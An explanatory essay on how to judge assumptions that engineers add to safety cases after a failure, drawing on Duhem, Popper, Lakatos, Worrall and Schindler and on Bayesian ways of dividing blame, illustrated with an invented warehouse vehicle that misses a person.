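# Ad hoc assumptions added to safety cases after failures, and how to assess them

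## What is a safety case, and what does a failure do to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and regulators often read them before letting the system operate. If the system then fails, the engineers can often keep the argument's conclusion by adding an assumption, such as that the sensor had a fault that day or that nobody meant the system to work in fog. An *added assumption* may well be true, but it may also be a *patch*, which removes the conflict with the known failure and has no further consequence that anyone could check. A *testable addition*, together with the rest of the argument, also predicts something that could turn out false and that the engineers did not use to construct the addition. Philosophers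 of science call an assumption *ad hoc* when someone introduces it to save a claim from a contrary result, though they disagree about what else makes this a fault.

### The parts of the argument

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry, asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, give the definition of the British firm Adelard, which starts from the "documented body of evidence" instead. Both definitions tie safety to a given application in a given environment. The use and the surroundings therefore belong to the claim, and anyone who later changes them has changed the claim. Safety cases come out of regulated industry: British law has required them of nuclear plants since 1965, and offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, as Rushby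 (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments about security or reliability.)

Rushby divides a safety case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer builds a driverless vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse. The *main claim* of its safety case is that the vehicle misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the people who step into its path. A miss is a failure to detect the person in time to stop. The evidence is a log of 4,603 tests without a miss, which is enough for 99 per cent confidence in the claim.

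A safety case needs argument steps to get from the log to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, work through a very similar example, a case that rests a claim of reliability on random tests. The argument that the testing process is sound rests on three subclaims: the test oracle (whatever decides that a test counts as a pass) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. These subclaims entail the conclusion only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby call this added condition a side claim or side condition, sometimes an assumption, and they want evidence for it as for any other claim. Rushby has a similar example from aviation. An engineer who shows that some element of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two still has to assume that there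 is no fourth mode.

Such statements are called *auxiliary assumptions*. They are everything besides the main claim that is needed to predict what people will observe. The safety case for the warehouse vehicle relies on many of them, and most are easy to overlook. It assumes that the people in the tests moved roughly as warehouse staff do, that the lighting was roughly the same as in the warehouse, that the cameras on the production vehicles are as good as the one on the test vehicle, and that the log records misses correctly.

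Rushby finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other subclaim, since the claim above them needs all of them to be true. In practice the difference can be large, because an author can state an assumption without supporting it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this in early drafts. Where a step has a gap, they suggest adding a side claim that says something is missing, which makes the step formally complete and keeps the lack of evidence visible as a reminder. An assumption added after a failure, without evidence, has the same logical form but isn't labelled as a gap.

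The remaining part of a safety case is its *defeaters*, which are stated reasons why a claim or a step of the argument may be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect assumptions among the sources of defeaters and gives the example of a small drone. The claim is that the drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that unexpected wind shear or turbulence may occur higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that *undercut* a claim, because there is too little evidence or it does not bear properly on the claim, from defeaters that *rebut* a claim, because some evidence contradicts it. A reviewer's complaint that the warehouse tests all took place at midday would be an undercutting defeater. The vehicle's failure to detect a person is at least a candidate for a rebutting one.

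Authors can legitimately respond to a defeater in several ways. They can show by closer analysis that it is not a defeater, or they can change the system, the argument or both so that it no longer applies. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly accept strengthening a side condition, along with its evidence, as a proper response. They also allow some doubts to remain, provided that somebody has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. Not every case reaches such a decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a published argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and finds that the argument leaves open whether one defeater will be mitigated or remain as a residual doubt.

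So revising a safety case after a failure is not a sign of bad faith, and it would be more worrying if nobody revised it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is a document for the whole life of a system, from the start of development to decommissioning.

### What a failed prediction shows

Sometimes a failure shows clearly which assumption was false. In a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, equipment cooled by liquid helium discharged helium into the surrounding insulation vacuum. The earlier risk analysis had assumed a maximum credible flow for such an event. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), the actual flow was about ten times that maximum, and engineers had to reassess the protective equipment against a larger set of possible accidents. Because the assumption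 was a specific number, it could be compared directly with the flow in the accident, which left little to argue about.

Most failures are less obliging. Write H for the main claim, A for the auxiliary assumptions taken together, and E for what they lead people to expect. Then the logic of a failed prediction is this:

> From (H and A) follows E.
> Not-E.
> So not both H and A.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose that A consists of four assumptions. Together with the main claim, H, that makes five statements, each true or false, so there are 32 possible combinations. The failure rules out only the combination in which all five are true. H is still true in 15 of the remaining 31.

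This is the Duhem problem, named after Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who wrote at the turn of the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he said that a failed experiment shows there is at least one error among the propositions behind the prediction, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us." Duhem confined the point to physics, but later philosophers have tended to think it holds in every field of inquiry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

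The standard illustration is the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. Gillies (1995) explains in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that Newton's laws of motion and gravity do not yield an orbit by themselves; astronomers also have to assume, for instance, that only gravity acts on the planets. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and blamed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets. They worked out where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, by some 41 seconds of arc per century. Leverrier tried the same repair and postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. The discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until 1915, when Einstein proposed a replacement for Newton's theory. The two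 anomalies had looked much alike, and the logic of the failed prediction was the same in both.

Duhem thought scientists should use "good sense" to decide what to revise, but he offered no rule for it. His example was the physicist Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by repeatedly altering and adding auxiliary assumptions. Biot gave up after Foucault measured light travelling more slowly in water than in air, although logic did not compel him to. Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the planets as a reason to doubt that good sense helps much. The philosopher Ivanova notes that others have since proposed strategies for locating the error.

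Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's thesis does not imply that a hypothesis can always be rescued by adjusting other assumptions, even though it may be impossible to refute the hypothesis conclusively in isolation. A suitable adjustment has to be available. For example, an engineer can blame a failure on a faulty camera only if the camera was in fact faulty.

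Engineers also have an advantage over physicists because they can examine many parts of a system separately. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from the state of the whole body, and contrasted him with a watchmaker, who takes the wheels out and examines them one by one. Technicians can work like the watchmaker on much of a warehouse vehicle, for example by unscrewing the camera and shining a lamp into it. But they can't isolate the assumption that the tests resembled the warehouse, so when checking statements of that sort, a safety engineer is much closer to the doctor.

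Existing procedures for maintaining safety cases help with part of this. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes indicators with set thresholds that engineers monitor while the vehicle is in use. A breach triggers a root-cause analysis, after which the engineers may recalibrate their initial assumptions or the thresholds, or restructure the argument. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends linking each part of a case to a hazard analysis of the system, so that when an incident invalidates an assumption, whoever maintains the case can see at once which parts to revise. These links are useful, but somebody must first decide which assumption the incident invalidated, which is the difficult part.

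*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a draft safety case by a company called RobotCorp and says that the strongest analysis possible at that stage would be conditional: the top claim would follow if the assumptions were true, the side claims satisfied, the defeaters mitigated and the evidence satisfactory. If the top claim then proved false, at least one of those conditions must have failed. Even after giving up the claim, RobotCorp would still have to find out which, if only because the same assumption may be in the safety case for its next product.

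### The vehicle misses someone

Now back to the warehouse. The vehicle has its 4,603 clean tests. Then, on a winter afternoon, it misses someone.

Whether this refutes the main claim depends on how the claim is worded. Gillies points out that some hypotheses can be refuted on their own. Kepler's first law is that planets move in ellipses, and it is false if enough observed positions of a planet do not lie on an ellipse. "The vehicle never misses anyone" would be a claim of this type, and one verified miss would refute it. But "at most 1 in 1,000" allows for misses, and a vehicle exactly at that limit has about a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one person in the first thousand. The schema above therefore has to be weakened for claims about rates. H and A together make a miss on any given occasion very unlikely, and when one happens, either H is false, something in A is false, or an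 unlikely event has occurred.

The manufacturer wants to keep the main claim, or as much of it as possible, and its engineers come up with three candidates for an added assumption:

- **Addition A:** the miss was a one-off.
- **Addition B:** the claim does not apply in low sun.
- **Addition C:** glare above a measurable brightness blinds the camera, and a filter prevents it.

(The letter in "addition A" has nothing to do with the A of the schema.)

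Addition A attributes the miss to chance and leaves the main claim and all the auxiliary assumptions unchanged. The vehicle returns to service the next morning without modification.

Addition B changes the main claim. It is a *scope restriction*, an addition that withdraws the claim from some operating conditions. The vehicle must now stand still when the sun is low or run without a safety case. A scope restriction is not suspect in itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews a case that Google DeepMind made for its AI models, recommends explicit conditions under which a safety case ceases to hold. But the manufacturer's original case covered the warehouse at any hour, with no such condition for light, and the manufacturer added the restriction after the miss.

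Addition C changes the auxiliary assumption about the camera. The old assumption was that the camera works in whatever light the warehouse has. The new one is that it works only up to a stated brightness, and that a filter keeps the glare below that level. The manufacturer has to buy the filter, and somebody has to measure the brightness.

Any one of the three additions removes the conflict between the safety case and the miss. B and C could both be right, since glare may be why low sun is a problem, but A and C are competing explanations of the miss. We still need to decide which of them to believe.

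## When do philosophers of science call an added hypothesis ad hoc?

The Latin phrase *ad hoc* means "for this". Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, starts from the *Oxford English Dictionary* definition, "formed, arranged, or done for a particular purpose only". By that definition, all three of the manufacturer's additions are ad hoc, because its engineers came up with each one to deal with the miss. But the hypothesis that Neptune existed was also ad hoc, since Adams and Leverrier proposed it to deal with the orbit of Uranus. Philosophers who use the term as a criticism therefore need a further condition that the Neptune hypothesis does not meet, and they have proposed several since the 1930s.

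### Does the addition make the system easier to refute?

Karl Popper wanted to separate empirical science from systems whose defenders never let them fail. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he admits that a determined defender can always save a system without breaking the rules of logic, by adding a hypothesis, adjusting a definition or casting doubt on the experimenter. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who had noticed long before that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

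Popper's remedy is a rule that scientists would have to adopt by choice. They would accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the system rules out more possible observations than before. He argues that a theory is informative only through what it rules out, so rescuing a theory by making it rule out less also makes it less informative.

As an exception, he considers it harmless to assume that an observation was an error if nobody can repeat it. Addition A, that the miss was a one-off, comes close to this. But the exception applies only if somebody has tried to repeat the observation, so the engineers would first have to drive the vehicle down the same aisle in the same light. The exception also suits physics better than safety engineering, because a physicist can ignore a stray result, but anyone who claims a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 has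 to count every miss.

Popper's example of a bad addition was the contraction hypothesis of Lorentz and FitzGerald. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the ether, and that the Earth's motion through the ether should affect how long light takes to cover a distance. In 1887 Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and back, and looked for a change in the interference pattern as they rotated the apparatus. They did not find the change they expected. Write L for the length of each arm, c for the speed of light and v for the speed of the apparatus through the ether. The ether theory gives these times for the round trip:

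> Along the direction of motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
> Across it: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the direction of motion should take longer. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that a body moving through the ether shrinks in the direction of its motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If L in the first line shrinks by that factor, the two times are equal and the expected change disappears.

This looks like a patch, because the shrinkage is exactly the amount required to save the theory. Popper wrote in 1934 that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences at all. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did have one, as Schindler recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the difference between the two travel times with the contraction included is 2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)), which still depends on v. The Earth's speed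 through the ether should change as the planet turns and orbits the Sun, so the interference pattern should drift. Kennedy and Thorndike looked for this drift in 1932 and did not find it. On Grünbaum's reading, the contraction hypothesis was therefore testable, and their experiment falsified it.

Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote to a later edition, but added that the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity and so might illustrate degrees of ad hocness. Laymon disputes Grünbaum's point in *Independent Testability*. He argues that the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment either could not in practice test the ether theory without contraction or, if we ignore the practical difficulties, becomes a version of Michelson and Morley's. So it can be hard to tell whether a test is really new, even when the apparatus is well understood.

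Popper's rule has a second, logical problem. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, goes through Grünbaum's proof that Popper never managed to define the increase in content that his rule requires. Scientists who repair a theory usually replace an assumption instead of just adding one. Before 1846, astronomers assumed there were seven planets, which ruled out an eighth anywhere in the sky. Adams and Leverrier replaced that assumption when they proposed an eighth planet. The old and new systems each rule out something the other allows, so neither has all of the other's content and more.

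Addition C has the same structure. The old safety case ruled out glare blinding the camera at any brightness. The new one predicts that glare will blind the camera above a certain brightness if the filter is missing, so we can't say that it forbids everything the old one did and more. Worrall accepts that Popper's definitions fail and thinks we should stop comparing total content. He would instead ask which correct predictions the change has brought, leaving out the data used to make the change.

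### Does it predict anything new, and does the prediction come true?

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought it a mistake to judge a theory in isolation. His essay *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, first published in 1970, considers a series of theories, each modifying the last to accommodate some anomaly. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some previously unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of those predictions. Lakatos calls the series degenerating if it is not both. In his view, an explanation of a fact is scientific only if it also explains a new fact.

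He also distinguished three senses in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc, which Schindler lists:

- The hypothesis makes no new predictions.
- It makes new predictions, but observers have confirmed none of them.
- It is not an integral part of the research programme's "positive heuristic", roughly its plan for which problems to tackle and how.

Worrall gives a good example of a hypothesis without new predictions. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had thrown out a giant comet, which passed close to the Earth and caused such events as the parting of the Red Sea. Other literate cultures of the time should have recorded catastrophes on that scale, but some left good records with no such events in them. Velikovsky replied that exactly these cultures had suffered collective amnesia. The amnesia hypothesis reconciles his theory with the missing records but leads to no further prediction that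 a historian could check.

Neptune and Vulcan show what the requirement of confirmation adds. In Worrall's reconstruction, Leverrier used the same procedure for both. He took Newton's laws as correct, allowed the number, masses and orbits of the planets to vary, and worked out what values would produce the observed orbit. Each time the result was a planet that astronomers could look for, and they looked hard for Vulcan too, searching near the Sun during eclipses.

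The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both made new predictions, so neither is ad hoc in the sense of making none. Only Vulcan is ad hoc in the sense of having no confirmed prediction. The lack of confirmation is a sensible reason to drop Vulcan, but not to criticize how Leverrier arrived at the idea, since he had arrived at Neptune in the same way. This second sense also makes the verdict depend on the date, because Neptune had no confirmed prediction either until observers found it. Yet Schindler, citing the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, reports that there is no evidence that astronomers at the time thought the Neptune proposal ad hoc or unsound.

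Lakatos wrote that logical analysis can show at once whether a theory has new consequences, but that confirming them may take an indefinite time. Someone who reviews a revised safety case the week after an accident can therefore usually tell only whether the revision has such consequences.

Addition A does badly even on those, because it makes no new prediction. If the miss was a one-off, the vehicle should go on missing at most 1 in 1,000 people, but the original safety case already implied that. Addition C does make a new prediction, which an engineer can test by shining a lamp of known brightness at the camera and seeing whether it fails.

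The requirement that a repair fit the programme's plan is harder to apply. It is meant to exclude a series of repairs that each have some small success but nothing in common. A physicist can often identify a research programme's plan, but a manufacturer may never have written one down for its vehicle, and a reviewer who infers it from earlier repairs is likely to find that the engineers disagree.

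### Did the evidence go into the hypothesis?

Velikovsky's hypothesis also shows a problem with requiring new predictions. His revised theory correctly implies that the cultures with amnesia left no record of the comet, which the original theory did not imply. If that counts as a prediction, he made a successful one. Worrall doesn't count it because Velikovsky used the missing records to decide which cultures had amnesia.

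Elie Zahar had introduced the underlying idea in 1973. Lakatos's demand for unexpected facts causes trouble when a theory explains something already known. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's anomalous orbit, for example, still counted as a triumph for his theory. Zahar therefore proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was built to solve, regardless of when the fact was discovered. Worrall's narrower test is whether the scientist used the data to construct the hypothesis.

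The rule exists because scientists can easily make a theory fit data they already have. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes Worrall's complaint that any core idea can be built into a system with the right consequences. If such consequences were all that mattered, the evidence would never favour one core idea over another. When a scientist reads the value of some quantity off the data, the resulting theory is bound to agree with those data. Had the data been different, the scientist would have read off a different value and the theory would have agreed equally well.

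Worrall adds two qualifications that matter for safety cases. First, an anomaly that prompts someone to look for a new hypothesis can still serve as evidence if it did not supply any of the hypothesis's details. Second, data that did supply the details can still support the auxiliary assumption, even conclusively, if we take the main theory for granted, but they cannot support the theory as a whole. For example, if the manufacturer's engineers used the miss to work out how much glare blinds the camera, the miss may be good evidence about the glare, but it is not evidence that the vehicle misses at most 1 in 1,000 people.

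The rule allows for degrees, as Worrall shows with the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky. Ptolemy's followers placed the Earth at rest and explained this motion with epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. "Adding an epicycle" has become a byword for ad hoc repair, but the epicycle also led to a further prediction. If a planet looks brighter when it is closer, it should be brightest in the middle of its backward motion, and it is. Copernicus's theory explains both facts without being fitted to either. On his theory, the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, which makes Mars seem to go backwards, and Mars is then at its closest. Both facts therefore support Copernicus's theory, while only the change in brightness supports Ptolemy's.

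We can't apply the rule to a statement without knowing where it came from. Suppose two engineers write the same statement about glare. One derived it from the miss, and the other derived it from the camera's data sheet without having heard about the miss. Under the rule, the miss is independent evidence for the second engineer's safety case but not for the first's, although the two documents may be word for word the same. Some people find this absurd because they think support should depend only on what the hypothesis says and the evidence. Worrall would reply that the first engineer's statement could hardly have failed to fit the miss.

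### Does anything else support it?

In 1975 Leplin tried to define ad hocness by a list of conditions that must all be met. Schindler counts twelve. One is that the hypothesis has no empirical support apart from the anomaly that prompted it. Another is that it has no theoretical support, meaning that no principle of another viable theory gives a good reason to propose it. A third is that the theory has other problems, and there is reason to think they are connected with the anomaly. Schindler objects to this last condition because a theory with only one problem can still be defended with an ad hoc hypothesis. The warehouse vehicle's only known problem is the miss, so on Leplin's definition no explanation of that miss could be ad hoc, however poor.

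Schindler keeps theoretical support as the only test. Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis to save a theory from contrary data, and those data are evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its negation. Such a reason might be a derivation, a causal explanation or a known regularity that covers the case. The theory that supplies the reason needs evidence of its own, since otherwise anyone could invent a theory to supply one.

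This explains the reaction to the contraction hypothesis better than testability does. Einstein called it ad hoc and Michelson thought it rather artificial, but the historian Gerald Holton found that nobody at the time was much interested in its independent predictions. Lorentz himself was troubled by a gap in the theory. To explain why bodies contract, he had to assume that the forces holding matter together change with motion just as electrical forces do, and in 1895 he admitted that there was no reason to assume this. Twenty years later he told Einstein in a letter that the hypothesis would have looked less ad hoc if he had stressed the connection with electrical forces more. Schindler concludes that Lorentz found some reasons but not good ones, partly because his explanation needed an electrostatic equilibrium that cannot exist.

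Others, including Zahar and Grünbaum, think the charge of being ad hoc applies only to the early version of Lorentz's theory. His 1904 theory had further testable consequences, for example that a body's mass depends on its velocity.

Schindler also uses the Higgs mechanism, by which particles acquire mass, to argue that a hypothesis can still be ad hoc after it is confirmed. Before physicists found the Higgs particle, many of them complained that the mechanism was arbitrary. They had to put the particle masses in by hand, and the theory needed an unexplained fine-tuning of the Higgs mass by 34 orders of magnitude. The particle's discovery resolved none of these complaints.

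Schindler also gives a less convincing example, the suggestion that God planted fossils to test our faith. If this covers all fossils, every newly found fossil agrees with it, yet it is plainly ad hoc. He concedes a possible reply, that independent support has to be of a different kind from the original evidence. Lakatos had similarly argued that someone who generalizes from one white swan to "all swans are white" can expect only more evidence of the same kind.

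The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc on Schindler's definition, because Newtonian mechanics gave a good reason to expect another planet once astronomers knew how Uranus moved. By the same reasoning, the Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc either. Copernicus's claim about the stars is harder to classify. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year. Nobody could see this shift, and Copernicus answered that the stars were much further away than people thought. Schindler counts this answer as ad hoc because it conflicted with the accepted background theories. But Copernicus's theory and the missing shift gave a reason to expect distant stars, just as Newton's theory and the orbit of Uranus gave a reason to expect Neptune. The difference is that astronomers had no objection to a planet beyond Uranus. So background knowledge, which can be wrong, seems to decide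 between the two cases.

Two other accounts put the emphasis elsewhere. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* treats a solution as ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. That fits addition A, since "it was a one-off" is what people tend to say when they have no diagnosis. *Moving Too Fast* sets a much stricter standard. A hypothesis that scientists accept because of contrary evidence is ad hoc unless the core of the theory, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence together entail it. To meet that standard the manufacturer would have to show that glare was the only explanation left, which would be a tall order after one miss. (There are probabilistic accounts too: in *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) the fault is that the addition was improbable beforehand, given the theory.)

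Holton was more sceptical, and concluded from the history that judgments of ad hocness are partly a matter of taste. Scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc tend to call it "artificial" and "contrived" as well, and they disagree with one another and sometimes change their own minds. Schindler replies that some of them may have been mistaken. He adds that if ad hocness were no real defect, anyone could patch any theory at will and nobody would have grounds to object.

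### The tacking objection

Anyone can make a patch "testable", and so satisfy a rule that requires only new predictions, by adding an unrelated prediction to it. Suppose the manufacturer's revised safety case says, "The miss was a one-off, and the new batteries will last a ten-hour shift." The claim about the batteries is new and easy to check, and the engineers did not use it to explain the miss. If the batteries do last, the addition has a confirmed prediction, but the explanation of the miss is no better than it was.

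The natural reply is that the new consequence has to follow from the addition working together with the rest of the theory. Here the prediction about the batteries follows from the statement about the batteries, and the rest of the safety case has nothing to do with it. Popper makes a related remark in a footnote. If someone succeeds in presenting a theory as a testable part joined to an untestable one, he writes, we know that we can drop an untestable component. A reviewer can do the same with an addition:

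> Remove the part that explains the failure.
> If the new prediction still follows, the explanation did not produce it.

The prediction about the batteries still follows without the one-off. But the safety case implies that the camera will fail under a bright lamp only if it includes Addition C, the statement that glare blinds the camera.

A stubborn author could get round this as well by writing, "The miss was a one-off, and if it was a one-off, the new batteries will last a ten-hour shift." The prediction now disappears when we remove the claim that the miss was a one-off. But the new wording is logically equivalent to the old one, so no rule about logical form will exclude one and admit the other. The problem with the new wording is that nobody has any reason to believe the "if". A reviewer can see this only by knowing something about vehicles and asking Schindler's question about the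 link between explanation and prediction. Addition C has such a link, because it is ordinary knowledge that cameras stop producing a usable image when too much light reaches the sensor.

### What a reviewer can tell from the document

Some of these criteria can be applied by reading, and others need information that a safety case may not contain.

| Question about the addition | Proposed by | What the reviewer needs |
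|---|---|---|
| Does it lead to a new prediction, apart from the known failure? | Popper, Lakatos | The old and new versions of the argument |
| Does the prediction depend on the explanation of the failure? | The reply to the tacking objection | Both versions, and enough engineering to judge the link |
| Does the theory or accepted knowledge support it? | Leplin, Schindler | The document and knowledge of the field |
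| Has a new prediction come true? | Lakatos | Results obtained after the revision |
| Did the authors build it from the evidence they now cite? | Zahar, Worrall | Dated records of how they arrived at it |
| Does it fit the programme's own plan? | Lakatos | The plan and the earlier repairs |

The question about new predictions is the only one a reviewer can nearly answer from the document alone, and even that one requires the version from before the failure. If the manufacturer has overwritten that version, nobody can tell which predictions are new.

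Only the history of an addition can show how the authors built it. Suppose the revised safety case says that glare above 40,000 lux blinds the camera. The engineers may have taken the figure from the manufacturer's data sheet or from a light meter running on the afternoon of the miss, and the sentence would be the same either way. If the figure came from the light meter, the miss cannot also serve as a test of it.

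These criteria don't test whether a hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that Vulcan existed was testable and in keeping with Newton's theory, but it was false. An ad hoc hypothesis can also turn out to be true. Max Planck introduced the quantisation of energy ad hoc to account for the radiation of hot bodies, and was unhappy about it. Schindler notes that physicists then worked for decades on a theory that would give good reasons for it. The stars are as far away as Copernicus needed them to be, although astronomers could not observe their yearly shift until the nineteenth century. The warehouse vehicle's miss may likewise have been a one-off. If so, addition A is true, but the manufacturer still has no evidence for it beyond its convenience.

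## How much does a failure support the assumption added to explain it?

The philosophers' criteria separate better additions from worse ones, but they don't measure how far a failure should lower our confidence in the main claim or raise our confidence in the explanation. Bayesians offer numbers for both. They treat a probability as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and have a rule for revising it when evidence comes in. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applies the rule to failed predictions. On his account, a failed prediction counts against all the statements behind it, by amounts that depend on how probable each statement was beforehand and how well the alternatives explain the result.

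### Dividing the blame

For the warehouse vehicle, consider two statements:

> H: the design meets the claim.
> A: the camera works in all the site's lighting.

H means that the design misses at most 1 in 1,000 people as long as its camera is working. Suppose that before the miss the engineers gave H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that H and A are independent, so that learning about one would not change anyone's confidence in the other. We also assume that the miss rules out H and A both being true, and that it is equally likely under each of the other three combinations. We can then remove the first row of the table below and scale up the other rows until they add up to 1.

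| Combination | Before the miss | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

H has fallen from 0.9 to 0.78, while A has fallen from 0.6 to 0.13, so the camera gets most of the blame. The general formula is:

> P(H given the failure) = P(H)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H)P(A))

The numerator is the second row of the table, and the denominator is the sum of the rows that remain after we strike out the first. The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a slightly more general version in 2001, and *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) sets it out. The formula is easier to remember as odds. The new odds on H are the old odds multiplied by the prior probability that A was false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 9 × 0.4 gives 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.78, as before.

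Now suppose the engineers had been nearly sure of the camera and given A a probability of 0.95. The new odds on H are 9 × 0.05, or 0.45 to 1, so the probability of H falls to 0.31, while that of A falls only to 0.66. The miss and the initial confidence in the design are the same as before, but the miss now counts mostly against the design.

So authors who were nearly certain of an assumption before a failure cannot blame it afterwards without also losing much of their confidence in the design. If the manufacturer claims that it never trusted the camera much, it admits that its original safety case was weak. That case needed both H and A, and if A had a probability of only 0.6, the two together had a probability of 0.54. No regulator would knowingly have let the vehicle operate on that basis.

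Running the lamp test is a more demanding way to blame the camera. If the camera fails in light as bright as the low sun in the warehouse, A is false, whatever happened on the afternoon of the miss. The miss was then equally likely whether or not the design is good, so it no longer counts against H, and the probability of H returns to 0.9. This holds even for the engineers who started with A at 0.95. However, they risk lowering the probability of H further by running the test. If glare accounted for half of their original doubt about the camera and the camera passes, the probability of H falls from 0.31 to 0.19.

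The miss supports addition C, the glare explanation, less than the table may suggest. If A is false, some lighting on the site makes the camera fail, but that could be darkness or a flickering lamp instead of glare. The engineers gave A a probability of 0.6. If half of their remaining 0.4 was on glare, the miss raises the probability of glare from 0.2 to 0.43, which is still less than an even chance. Addition C also includes the claim that a filter prevents the problem, and the miss is no evidence for that. A high probability for H also doesn't make the vehicle safe to run, since H assumes a working camera.

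### When the conditions do not hold

Whether H and A are independent depends partly on how we define them. If H had been "the vehicle meets the claim in this warehouse", a camera that fails in sunlight would have counted against H directly. Dorling thinks that defining the auxiliary assumption carefully can make the two independent in realistic cases. This may be optimistic for safety cases, because the same people often produce both the design and the evidence about its parts. An engineer who learns that nobody checked the camera in sunlight has reason to suspect that other checks were missed too.

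The miss doesn't strictly refute H and A together either, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows for some misses. Suppose a miss is a tenth as likely if both statements are true as it is under any other combination. For the engineers who gave A a probability of 0.95, the probability of H then falls to 0.57 instead of 0.31. The probability that both statements are true and the miss was a one-off is 0.37, so the one-off explanation is a reasonable guess after one miss. On the same assumptions, a second miss lowers that probability to 0.06.

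The remaining condition, that the miss is equally likely under the other three combinations, affects the result most. Dorling's main example shows how much. Observations suggested that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this. Astronomers regarded the agreement as a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, which meant the observations conflicted with the theory, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to change the Earth's rotation noticeably.

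Critics of science might call this dogmatism. Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, the same numbers as in the first vehicle calculation, and finds that the theory falls only to 0.897. The reason is that Newton's rivals were in just as much trouble. He estimates that theories capable of producing an effect of roughly the right size made up only about 2 per cent of the probability that astronomers gave to the rivals. Allowing for this changes the formula to:

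> New odds on H = old odds on H / (1 + r × old odds on A)

Here r is the probability of the failure when only H is false, divided by its probability when A is false. If r is 1, we get the earlier formula back. With Dorling's value of 1/50, even an auxiliary assumption with a starting probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.17, while the theory falls only to 0.75.

The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman made a related criticism of Strevens in 2005. Strevens assumes that the failure affects H only by refuting the combination of H and A. They argued that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. Strevens defended the formula on the grounds that it isolates one effect of the failure and that any others need separate treatment. Gershman also notes Strevens's caveat that the formula does not hold when the data bear on H in other ways, but considers such cases probably rare. *The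 Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two models and prefers Dorling's. Dorling's is also the better choice for a safety case, because people usually know more about a failure than that it happened, and his formula can take those details into account.

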